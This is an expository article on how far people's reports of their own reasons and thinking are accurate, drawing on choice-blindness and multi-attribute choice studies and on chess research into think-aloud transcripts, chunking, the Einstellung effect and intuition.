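In the best-known study of this kind, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why, under the guise of a consumer survey. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with smells.

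Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people have access to the process that leads from a stimulus to a response, but accepted that people know what they are attending to, and know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. On their account, a shopper explaining her choice of stockings considers what usually makes stockings good, such as the knit or the sheerness, and gives that as her reason, instead of recalling how she chose. She is right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

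This account predicts that outside observers, who share the shopper's ideas about what causes what, will explain her choice as well as she can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the file mentioned that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each judgement. Observers who never saw the file estimated how such details would affect their own judgements.

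| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where most people already know what should count, and the observers were just as accurate there. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same common-sense theories.

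However, each of these correlations covers only five details. With so few points, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90, so the readers may have had considerable insight into their other judgements. The figures also compare average reports with average effects, so a reader who knew exactly how the spilled coffee had affected her would not stand out among others who had no idea. The close agreement between readers and observers on all four judgements is better evidence for the theory than the readers' low accuracy.

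### Switched photographs

In the stockings experiment, people at least knew which pair they had chosen. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people would explain a choice they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

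People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. According to Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, the figure rose to 26% when the researchers counted people who showed signs of having noticed later. People who noticed one switch became more suspicious, so the researchers also calculated a rate that excluded all trials after a person's first detection. That rate was 20%, and 28% among people who could look at the faces for as long as they liked.

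People who missed a switch usually went on to justify a choice they had not made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that some mentioned features that only the substituted photograph had, so those features could not have been their reason for choosing the original. This looks like clear confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons.

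Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented the effect, which they call choice blindness, as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. They compared the wording of explanations for switched and unswitched photographs, and found no significant difference in features such as certainty, detail and emotion. They inferred that people may be making up their reasons even when nobody deceives them. But people can describe a false memory just as they would a true one, so similar wording does not show that the two kinds of explanation have the same origin.

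Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 students and the same photographs, but after one of the three switches, the experimenter handed the photograph back face down and conducted a guided interview to help the student relive the moment. She asked the student to return to the instant when the two faces appeared and describe what happened next, step by step, but never asked why. One student might recall zooming in on a mouth, and another imagining how the woman would react to a greeting. After 17 to 45 minutes, the student turned the photograph over.

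Students detected 20 of the 25 switches that followed an interview (80%), compared with 16 of the 48 that they explained in the ordinary way (33%). These totals include students who only later showed that they had noticed, in some cases after the experimenters had revealed the trick. After an interview, students noticed 32% of the switches as soon as they turned over the photograph, compared with 10% in the ordinary trials.

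The difference is large, but it may have little to do with access to reasons. Students who spend half an hour recalling a face will remember it better, and these students did so before the wrong photograph could interfere with their memory. The interviewer also knew that the photograph was the wrong one and could have given hints. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the transcripts contain no hints about the face, and that an interviewer who wanted students to notice the switch could only encourage them to remember accurately, which is the purpose of the method. This reply addresses hints but not rehearsal. To test the effect of rehearsal, another group would have to spend the same time describing the two faces without describing how they chose.

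### People who noticed and said nothing

All these detection rates depend on people speaking up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the switch and keep quiet. They ran the task on a computer and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing every pair.

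In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer showed the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. People mentioned 56% of the switches at the time. Afterwards they correctly identified 84%, including 115 of the 138 they had not mentioned. Ten people never mentioned a switch. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway. If their memories are right, these people were playing along rather than confabulating, because they knew the reasons were not their own.

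The result was weaker in the second experiment, where 23 people judged black-and-white faces like those in the original study. They identified only 20 of the 68 switches they had not mentioned. They also wrongly picked about 9% of the trials without a switch, so about six of the 20 may have been lucky guesses. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, which could explain both this result and some of the original one.

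In both experiments, pupils widened more after switched pictures than after unswitched ones, whether or not people mentioned the switch. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people had noticed. But in the experiment with faces, pupils also widened after switches that people neither mentioned nor identified later. Those people may have noticed and then forgotten, or their pupils may have reacted to a mismatch they weren't aware of. The answers on the sheet are better evidence that people noticed, though someone could have worked out afterwards which pictures must have been wrong. Choice blindness with faces therefore probably happens, but less often than the original participants' reports suggested.

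### When a failure to report shows unawareness

In studies of how people choose stockings or photographs, researchers infer that a person was unaware of something because the person didn't report it. In their 2014 critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks argue that many such inferences rest on poor questions. They set four conditions for a fair test of awareness, including reliability and sensitivity. By "reliability" they mean freedom from pressures such as embarrassment, not consistency across repeated measurements. Their "sensitivity" does not refer to d′.

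| Condition | What it requires | How a study could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Social pressure does not change the answer | A shopper denies that position mattered because the idea sounds silly |
| Relevance | The question concerns the information that guided the choice | The interviewer asks about position when the shopper was following a rule about order |
| Immediacy | The question comes during the choice or straight after it | The researcher asks a week later, when the person has forgotten |
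| Sensitivity | The conditions help the person to remember | A person has to explain a choice between two faces without seeing both again |

The stockings experiment does well on immediacy, since the interviewers asked as soon as people had chosen, but poorly on relevance. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people may have been following a shopper's habit of looking along the row and choosing only after seeing everything. A shopper might, for example, prefer the latest pair unless an earlier one was better. With identical pairs, she would always choose the last one she examined, which would be on the right if she started on the left. She could truthfully deny that she cared about position, and might have described her rule if asked how she chose.

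*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings case, argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. This distinction helps to defend introspection, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to know what caused a choice. If people can describe how they decided but not what influenced them, "because it was sheerer" is still poor evidence of the cause.

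People can also give a true reason that is not the one the experimenter had in mind. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then had to name a detergent. The expected answer was Tide. Across eight such tasks, memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". But if 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it did not need the word pairs, and reasons like a mother's choice of detergent may well have been the true ones. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged this difficulty, and also that people in some of their studies might have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

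Asking more directly doesn't solve the problem, because the question can suggest the answer. When the experimenters asked whether the word pairs had had an effect, about a third of the students said they probably had. For one of the eight target words, more than twice as many students claimed to have been influenced as actually were.

In a commentary on the review, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that studies of unconscious influence are only as convincing as their measures of awareness, and warn of perverse incentives in this research. One such incentive could arise because vague or late questions make people look unaware, so a researcher who asks carelessly is more likely to have a surprising result to publish.

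### Recovering people's reasons from a hundred choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) worked out each person's reasons from a long series of choices, rather than planting a hidden cause, and compared those reasons with what the person said. The five studies had 1,144 participants after exclusions, recruited online to match the US population in age, race and gender. In three studies, people made choices and reported on them. In the other two, observers tried to work out how those people had chosen.

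Each chooser made 100 choices between two options described in a table of nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third they were real films, rated on qualities such as plot and dialogue, and at the end people had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Choosers were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

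The standard theory says that a person gives each attribute a weight, w, according to how much they care about it. If x is how well an option does on an attribute, then

value of an option = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

and the person picks the option with the higher value. Many people use shortcuts instead. They may consider only the most important attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or note only which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. These shortcuts can lead to different choices. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and Home B scores 0.3 and 1.0.

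| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | 0.415 | 0.425 | B |
| Size only | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Equal weights | 0.7 | 1.3 | B |
| Weighted, but counting only which home is better | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

One choice reveals little, but a computer can find the weights and method that best fit a hundred choices. Morris and colleagues tested their program on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew, and it recovered both. Only about 40% of the real participants used full weighing. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody did, so they may have marked people as wrong for accurately describing a shortcut.

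After the hundred choices, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also said how well a description of each shortcut matched what they had done. For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine estimated from the choices.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 237 | 251 | 235 |
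| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average correlation without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, and they could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. The third row shows that the result does not depend on them. People were less accurate about their method. Guessing would have been right one time in six (17%), so they did two to three times as well as chance, but more than half still got some part of their method wrong.

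Morris and colleagues also described the first two studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. For the weights, the scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The scientists' average prediction for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right. So they underestimated how well people know what matters to them, but not how well people know how they combine those factors.

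Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Factors such as how well people understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of the variation. Questionnaires about how introspective people think they are did not predict accuracy, so researchers can't use them to identify people whose reports are reliable.

### What the observers could not know

People might have produced accurate reports without any introspection. Someone who notices that she kept picking the larger home can infer that size matters to her, just as a friend watching her could. She might also rely on the common belief that people care about size. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each observer all of one original participant's choices and paid the observers for accuracy. The original participants received no such payment.

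Observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the whole method correctly, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weaker. Observers could infer from the same choices and had the same general beliefs about homes and films, so the gap must come from something only the choosers had.

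Nisbett and Wilson themselves proposed that a person's report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Morris and colleagues' participants passed a harder version of this test, because the observers in their study saw every choice, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's worked from a summary of the situation.

However, the choosers' extra information may not have come from introspection. Someone who has lived beside a main road may know that she hates traffic, and could report giving it a heavy weight without remembering the task. Morris and colleagues think such self-knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were similar to the chooser in age, race and other such characteristics. These checks are indirect, because two people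 of the same age and race can feel very differently about traffic.

In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson suggested testing this more directly by asking people for their weights before they see the options. If those weights predicted the choices as well as the later reports did, people could have given the later reports without having observed themselves choosing. In Morris and colleagues' studies, people gave their weights only after choosing.

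Nisbett and Wilson could also say that a weight is closer to an evaluation than to a process, and they always accepted that people know their evaluations. If so, "I cared most about size" reports content, and people's modest success in naming their method is the better measure of access to process. But observers were also worse at naming the method, which we would not expect if people had no access to process.

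The two lines of research also concern different influences. Nisbett and Wilson chose influences they expected people to miss. Morris and colleagues used influences that participants could read in a table, and people can usually report what they have attended to, as Ericsson and Simon's model predicts. Most decisions outside the laboratory don't come with such a table, and some, such as whom to hire, involve reasons people would prefer not to admit. Even in a task as orderly as chess, players are sometimes wrong about how they searched for a move. An employer could put some trust in a ranking of what mattered in choosing an office, but much less in a manager's assurance that a candidate's looks had no effect.

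### Whether people can learn to notice more

In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted basketball passes in a video, and many failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Anyone who was looking for the gorilla saw it easily. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (Morris, 2025) proposes that people likewise miss many of their own mental events because they aren't attending to them. Morris calls this internal inattentional blindness. If he is right, some processes that psychologists regard as unconscious are merely unattended, and people could learn to notice them.

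He does not expect training to reveal everything. Suppose a woman judges how common murder is by how easily examples come to mind. With practice, she might notice that she was calling up examples and that they came easily, but not how her memory found them. His proposal also allows that, before training, people may be dimly aware of such mental events and forget them at once.

The most common evidence is the testimony of therapists, meditation teachers and their clients, many of whom say that practice made them aware of thoughts they used to miss. Morris accepts that a large number of anecdotes does not amount to good evidence, and that people could be wrong about their own improvement. The experimental evidence is thin:

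- Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to attend to their spontaneous reactions to social groups, and found that they could then predict their own scores on a test of implicit attitudes, which people often find surprising. They may have noticed the reactions, or have inferred them from what they knew about prejudice.
- Carpenter and colleagues gave people feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy in a visual task. Their confidence became more accurate, and the improvement carried over to a memory task. People may have gained better access to their judgements, or learned to use better clues to when they were likely to be wrong.
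- Petitmengin and colleagues' interviews helped people to detect switched photographs, possibly by giving them practice at remembering a face.

Training observers did not settle the dispute over imageless thought, and people who advocate training today could dismiss any failure by saying that the participants needed more practice. Researchers can prevent this only if they decide in advance how much training is enough and have an independent measure of what people are supposed to notice.

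Morris describes experiments that would provide such a measure. In one, researchers would train some participants to attend to their own thoughts, give every participant a task like the choice between homes, and see whether the trained group reported weights closer to those recovered from their choices. Observers would receive the same training. If the training improved people's reports about themselves more than observers' judgments of someone else's reasons, better inference would be unlikely to explain the improvement.

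He also suggests a test based on familiarity. People tend to like a picture more after seeing it several times, though they usually deny that familiarity influenced them. The effect disappears if the showings come one after another, an exception hardly anyone would infer from common sense. If trained people reported that familiarity had influenced them when the showings were spread out but not when they came together, they would probably be noticing the influence itself.

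## Using chess players' reports of their thinking

People who chose between homes had used the same method a hundred times before they described it, but a chess player may spend a quarter of an hour on a single move, trying out and rejecting several others, and forget much of this by the end. Adriaan de Groot was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an international player when he began to study how players choose moves. He first tried interrupting the thinker every two minutes to ask what had happened. When he tested this on himself, he couldn't carry on normally after the interruptions, so he asked players to think aloud instead.

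### De Groot's experiments

De Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, describes the sessions he held between 1938 and 1943. His players included six grandmasters, two of whom, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, had been world champion. He also tested four masters, two women's champions and ten weaker players, who ranged from strong Amsterdam experts to ordinary club members. Some sessions took place during a tournament in the Netherlands, and others on the ship that carried the chess teams to Buenos Aires in 1939. Tartakower, one of the grandmasters, produced a transcript in Weymouth harbour while the ship waited for a contraband inspection.

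Each player sat at a real board, looked at an unfamiliar position from an actual game and had to choose a move as if the game were their own. De Groot told them, "Please voice everything that comes into your head regardless of its correctness." He wrote down what they said, since he had no tape recorder. A session ended only when the player moved a piece, because several players announced a move and then went on thinking.

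Some players reported their thinking better than others. Euwe spoke easily and thought his transcripts gave a fair picture of his thinking in real games. Salo Flohr struggled to put his thoughts into words and kept falling silent. Tartakower, who was also a chess journalist, avoided any judgement for a long time and instead made polished remarks about the battle on the board. De Groot thought that Tartakower, in this part of the transcript, was searching more for safe phrases than for a move.

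The players also didn't all try equally hard. The grandmasters had nothing at stake and rarely concentrated for more than five to ten minutes. Some weaker players felt they were taking an exam, or kept looking for a hidden winning move that didn't exist.

### Coding a transcript

In October 1939 the Dutch master Nico Cortlever spent fifteen minutes on an endgame in which his opponent had dangerous pawns. He could try to block them or attack the enemy king. He began, "Difficult: this is my first impression," and weighed his general prospects before examining any particular move. This first phase took up nearly a quarter of the lines in an average transcript.

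To code the rest, de Groot gave a letter to each first move the player examined. He then noted every fresh start, meaning each time the player began to examine a move, even one examined before. He also recorded depth, the number of half-moves (single moves by one side) the player looked ahead. The table shows this coding for the last part of Cortlever's transcript, and the depths include replies that Cortlever skipped over.

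| Move he examined | His comment | Half-moves ahead | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance a pawn near his king | "not worth much either" | 4 | Return to an earlier idea |
| Move the rook to a central file | "no good either" | 3 | New idea |
| Attack a pawn with the rook | "Maybe not so crazy" | 9 | Return to an earlier idea |
| Attack the same pawn with the rook | "Am I doing anything to him then?" | 6 | Fresh start on the same idea |
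| Move a bishop | "A little slow" | 3 | New idea |
| Advance a pawn on the far side | "no, that is nothing" | 3 | New idea |

He then attacked the pawn with his rook. In the fifteen minutes he had started examining a move fourteen times, but had considered only seven different moves. Five times he came back to a move after looking at another, and twice he started again on the move he had just been examining.

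When Cortlever first mentioned the rook move, he looked only one reply ahead, but by his fourth attempt he was working out how an attack might follow from it. De Groot often found players returning to a move and analysing it further, which he called progressive deepening. Across 46 transcripts, players considered an average of between four and five different first moves but started afresh about nine times. Few of them would have given these figures if he had asked how they chose a move, since players don't usually count such things during a game.

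The counts are less objective than they look. De Groot counted a fresh start on the same move only when he saw some sign that the player's thinking had changed, such as a pause, a general remark or a new assessment of the position. He relied largely on his own judgement and admitted that he had no strict guarantee against bias. If a second person had coded the same transcripts independently, the comparison would have shown how much the figures depended on him.

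### Better moves from similar searches

De Groot gave one position to nineteen players. White could win by using a strong attacking bishop to capture a knight, a trade that many players are reluctant to make. He compared five of the grandmasters with five experts, who were strong amateurs:

| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.6 minutes | 12.8 minutes |
| Different first moves examined | 4.2 | 3.4 |
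| Moves mentioned, for either side | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Moves mentioned per minute | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Greatest depth, in half-moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Players whose move would almost certainly have won | 4 | 0 |

De Groot concluded that nobody could generally tell a grandmaster's transcript from an expert's by such measures alone. For example, the grandmaster Paul Keres took six minutes, never looked more than five half-moves ahead and found the winning capture. One expert took 22 minutes, mentioned 61 moves, looked ten half-moves ahead and missed it. Many weaker players never mentioned the capture. Their difficulty was seeing it as a serious possibility, and more calculation of other moves wouldn't have helped.

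Ten transcripts are too few to show that strong players search no deeper than weaker ones, though people have often taken the results that way. The greatest depth each player reached ranged from 5 to 10 half-moves among the grandmasters and from 3 to 10 among the experts. With so much variation, the average difference of 0.2 half-moves has a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to 4.0, so the data are compatible with grandmasters looking four half-moves further ahead. The grandmasters also had little reason to search as hard as they would in a tournament.

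Some players also talk more than others, which makes the number of moves they mention a poor measure of how much they search. Euwe mentioned 76 moves and Alekhine only 20, though both were among the four grandmasters who chose well. De Groot described Alekhine's transcripts as little more than a summary of his thoughts.

Later researchers did find that stronger players search deeper. In 1981 the psychologist Neil Charness reported that average search depth rose by about 0.5 half-moves for every 200 points of Elo rating. A grandmaster is perhaps 400 points stronger than an expert, so the expected gap is about one half-move, which de Groot's experiment was much too small to detect. Another psychologist, Dennis Holding, used such findings to argue that search matters more to chess skill than de Groot had allowed. It probably does, but one extra half-move doesn't explain why a player who looked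 ten half-moves ahead never settled on the right first move.

### Evidence that players could not put into words

As Ericsson and Simon would expect, Keres could say that he was considering the capture, but his transcript doesn't show why it came to mind. De Groot suspected that years of experience let a master recognise what matters in a position within seconds. Players couldn't confirm this by thinking aloud, because the recognition would be over before they spoke.

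In 1944 de Groot tested it by showing four players positions from little-known master games, usually for between two and ten seconds. The players had about half a minute to organise their thoughts, then described what they had seen and reconstructed the position. They were Euwe, a grandmaster, de Groot himself, a master, an expert, and a weaker club player, who had slightly more time with some positions. De Groot awarded a point for each piece in the right place, with small adjustments for errors such as shifting a group of pieces by one file. Over fourteen positions, Euwe and de Groot each scored 93% of the points, the expert 68% and the club player 51%.

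The players' comments help explain the scores. Euwe saw one position with 22 pieces for five seconds and placed every piece correctly. He said he perceived the pieces "always in complexes", such as the whole cramped group around the black king. He also remembered that something was shutting the king in on one side and worked out that it must be a knight. The expert placed 17 pieces correctly but believed the two sides had equal material, when Black was two pieces ahead. So the reconstructions measured what players understood as well as what they remembered.

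The test had obvious weaknesses. There was only one player at each level, and one of the four was de Groot, who had designed the experiment. His colleague Cortlever did choose the positions, and de Groot's wife ran his sessions. More importantly, strong players might have better memories in general.

William Chase and Herbert Simon tested that possibility in 1973 by adding boards with randomly placed pieces. They too had a very small sample of one master, one strong amateur and one beginner. After seeing a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds, the master correctly replaced about sixteen pieces, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. With random positions, the master's advantage disappeared. The master's better memory was therefore specific to positions like those in real games.

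Chase and Simon explained this with the idea of a chunk, a familiar group of pieces that a player remembers as a single item. A castled king with its rook and three pawns might be one chunk to a master but five separate pieces to a beginner. If people can hold only a few items in mind at once, the master's few items cover much more of the board.

Chase and Simon also needed a way to tell where one chunk ended and the next began, since players couldn't say. They had the same three people copy a position that stayed in view, and watched them glance between the two boards. After one glance, players usually placed the pieces less than two seconds apart, but they took longer when they had to look again. Chase and Simon therefore treated a gap of more than two seconds during recall as the start of a new chunk.

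Chunks could explain good moves as well as good memory. If a master has learned which moves tend to work with a certain group of pieces, recognising the group will bring those moves to mind. The master would then examine a strong move early without being able to report where it came from.

Chase and Simon tested only three players, so their results can't separate the effects of skill from other differences between individuals. Their rule that a pause of more than two seconds marks a new chunk is also questionable, because a player can hold only so many pieces in one hand and might pause to pick up more. When researchers later moved the task to a computer, they found that masters' chunks were larger than Chase and Simon had reported, and Simon and the psychologist Fernand Gobet proposed bigger, more flexible patterns called templates.

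Other evidence doesn't depend on recall. Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001), in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, tracked players' eyes and limited how much of the board they could see around where they were looking. Experts could take in a far larger area than weaker players, but only when the pieces formed a structured position. In *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, Reingold and Sheridan (2023) likewise attribute experts' efficiency to long practice with the visual patterns of chess.

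Even so, a master might remember familiar patterns well without using them to find moves. To show that the patterns guide the search, researchers would have to change a pattern and see whether players then found different moves.

### A familiar mate hides a shorter one

A familiar pattern can also mislead. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes a 1942 experiment in which the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out quantities of water with three jugs. In one problem, they had to obtain 100 units using jugs that held 21, 127 and 3. They could fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After solving several problems this way, most people kept using the same method when a simpler one would have worked. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set.

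Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the effect in strong chess players. They designed a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every trained player learns, in which White gives up the queen to make Black block the king's last escape square. The other took three moves but was less familiar. Players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud as they searched.

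Anyone who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position, except that one black bishop was on a different square, where it prevented the smothered mate but not the shorter one.

| Level | Average Elo rating | Players | Found the shorter mate when both were possible | Found it when only the shorter mate was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 2443 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
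| Masters | 2305 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | 11 | 0% | 100% |

Every player who missed the shorter mate was capable of finding it. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the second version to weaker players, to estimate how much the familiar idea had impaired the stronger ones. Of players with an average rating of 1895, 63% found the mate, close to the 50% of international masters who found it when both mates were possible. Similar comparisons for masters and candidate masters also suggested a loss of about 600 rating points. The groups contained six to eleven players, so this is a rough estimate, but a player rated 600 points below an opponent would almost never win.

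The transcripts show that all the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, so the unsuccessful ones didn't fail because they had overlooked the instruction. They didn't give up sooner either. They typically searched for eight or nine seconds before settling on the smothered mate, while the successful players took between seven and ten seconds to find the shorter one.

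Strong players also underestimated the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to twelve other experts and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts expected 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters to find the shorter mate. One said no master would miss it.

These results don't show what players were doing in those eight or nine seconds. To find out, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recorded the eye movements of expert players in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008). The players were two new groups of candidate masters, according to the same researchers' *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010). One group saw the position with both mates, and nobody found the shorter one. The other group saw only the version without the smothered mate, and everybody solved it.

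Three squares on the board mattered only for the smothered mate, and four mattered only for the shorter one. Players in the first group said they were looking for a shorter solution, but they kept looking at the squares for the smothered mate and spent little time on the others. The second group at first divided their time about equally between the two sets of squares, then concentrated on those for the shorter mate just before announcing it.

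The familiar idea could still interfere after it had stopped working. Players who had first seen the position with both mates took 78 seconds on average to solve the second version, while players of similar strength who started with the second version took 37 seconds.

### Which part of the report was wrong

"I am looking for a shorter mate" can mean at least two things, and the eye movements are evidence against only one of them. They therefore don't establish that the players were wrong about their own thinking.

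The players' reports that they were searching can describe an intention, and in that sense they were probably true, since the players kept thinking after finding a mate they could have announced. The reports can also mean that the players were considering ideas different from the first one, which was mostly wrong. A person can know what they are trying to do without keeping track of which squares they are examining, so they could sincerely report the search and fail to notice how narrow it was.

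Even the second claim may have been partly true. Both mates begin with the same queen move, and a player trying to shorten the smothered mate would naturally keep looking at its squares, so they would be considering alternatives, but similar ones. A researcher who wants to know how widely someone searched should therefore ask which moves they considered, or count the moves in the transcript as de Groot did, rather than rely on "I looked for something else".

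Gaze isn't a perfect guide to thought, either. Experts take in much of a structured position at once, so they can consider a piece without looking straight at it, and masters can play several games without seeing any board. A player can also stare at one square while working out what will happen on another. Comparing the two groups makes the gaze evidence more convincing, because the eyes of the players who solved the problem moved to the right squares as they found the answer.

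Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, examined the problem further with 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. The players had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of twelve positions. Four of the positions contained a move in one corner of the board that seemed to lead to a familiar checkmate but didn't. In one of these, the familiar move was good, though there was a better one elsewhere on the board. In the other three, it was a blunder.

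In the first of these positions, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 club players chose the familiar move. Those who chose it kept looking at that corner until they answered. The nine experts who found a better move gradually looked elsewhere. In the other three positions, no expert and few club players chose the blunder, and both groups gradually looked elsewhere. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a bad move gives players a reason to keep searching, whereas a good one makes the problem seem solved. That is plausible, but the evidence about good moves comes from a single position, which every player saw before the other three.

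Sheridan and Reingold also interviewed the players afterwards, and here the reports agreed well with the eye movements. Most players said they had considered the familiar move first, and the recordings showed that on average the experts looked at that corner within about 0.4 seconds and the club players within 0.7. The nine successful experts said they had ruled out mate there and then considered the other side of the board. Six of the sixteen players who chose the familiar move had believed that it led to mate. The agreement is a little less impressive because the researchers showed everyone the position again with the corner marked, which may have prompted some answers.

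The interviews also helped explain the eye movements. The successful experts returned to the familiar corner more often than the others, in shorter glances. Some explained that they had been planning how the better move would help their pieces in that corner, and one described the route a knight could take to get there. From the recordings alone, a researcher might have thought that these players were stuck on the familiar idea. Sheridan and Reingold therefore warn against relying only on the share of time players spend looking at an area.

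### What transcripts are good for

De Groot quoted a rule from the German psychologist Karl Duncker, who had people think aloud while they solved practical and mathematical problems. Duncker's rule was that a transcript is fairly reliable about what it contains, but not about what it leaves out. When Cortlever said that a bishop move was "a little slow", he had almost certainly considered it, but he might have rejected other moves too quickly to mention them.

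Transcripts show the order of someone's thoughts, which makes them useful for testing theories of thinking. De Groot argued this in 1963, when psychologists had begun to write their theories as computer programs. A program might choose the same move as a grandmaster by a completely different method, so matching the final choice isn't enough. A researcher can also compare the program's steps with those in a transcript. For example, if the program predicts that players finish considering each move before taking up the next, Cortlever's repeated returns to the same rook move are evidence against it.

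Transcripts can also help to explain a particular mistake. If a player names the winning capture and dismisses it, they misjudged it. If they never name it, they may not have thought of it, but by Duncker's rule the transcript alone can't show that. A researcher could ask the player straight afterwards whether they had considered the capture, though the question might suggest the answer. A safer test, used by Bilalić and colleagues, would be to move the piece that makes the more familiar idea possible and see whether the player then finds the better move.

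## Measuring chess players' intuition by its accuracy

Players often can't say what brought a good move to mind, so much of the research on intuition in chess measures how accurate their moves are when they have little time to think.

### Five marks of expert intuition

Expert intuition is a fast judgement that is better than chance and that the expert cannot fully explain. A beginner's lucky guess doesn't qualify, because the beginner would not keep guessing right. A master's quick reply in a memorised opening doesn't qualify either, because the master can say exactly where the move came from.

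Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, use a longer list, which the psychologist Philippe Chassy and Fernand Gobet had proposed earlier. It has five marks, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others:

| Mark | How researchers have measured it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Experts perceive the key features rapidly | They show a position for a few seconds, then ask players to rebuild or evaluate it | Whether players also calculate in that time |
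| Experts don't know how they reached the judgement | Mostly they infer it from the lack of time to reason | Whether players could name their grounds if someone asked |
| Emotions are present | They have seldom recorded emotions while players judge positions | Whether a feeling comes with the judgement, and whether it is stronger when the judgement is right |
| Experts grasp the situation as a whole | They ask who stands better instead of asking for one good move | Whether players see a whole or combine a few parts |
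| Experts are right more often than chance | They score the answers against an engine | What counts as chance |

### Patterns or wholes

Gobet and Chassy explain these marks with template theory, Gobet and Simon's revision of chunking theory. A chunk that a player meets very often grows into a template, with a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. For example, the core might be a castled king behind its pawns, and one slot might hold the position of the nearest bishop. An expert can fill a slot in about a quarter of a second. Recognising the pattern brings back moves, as in the older theory, and also emotions that the player has come to associate with it through practice. The expert builds a view of the whole board from these parts.

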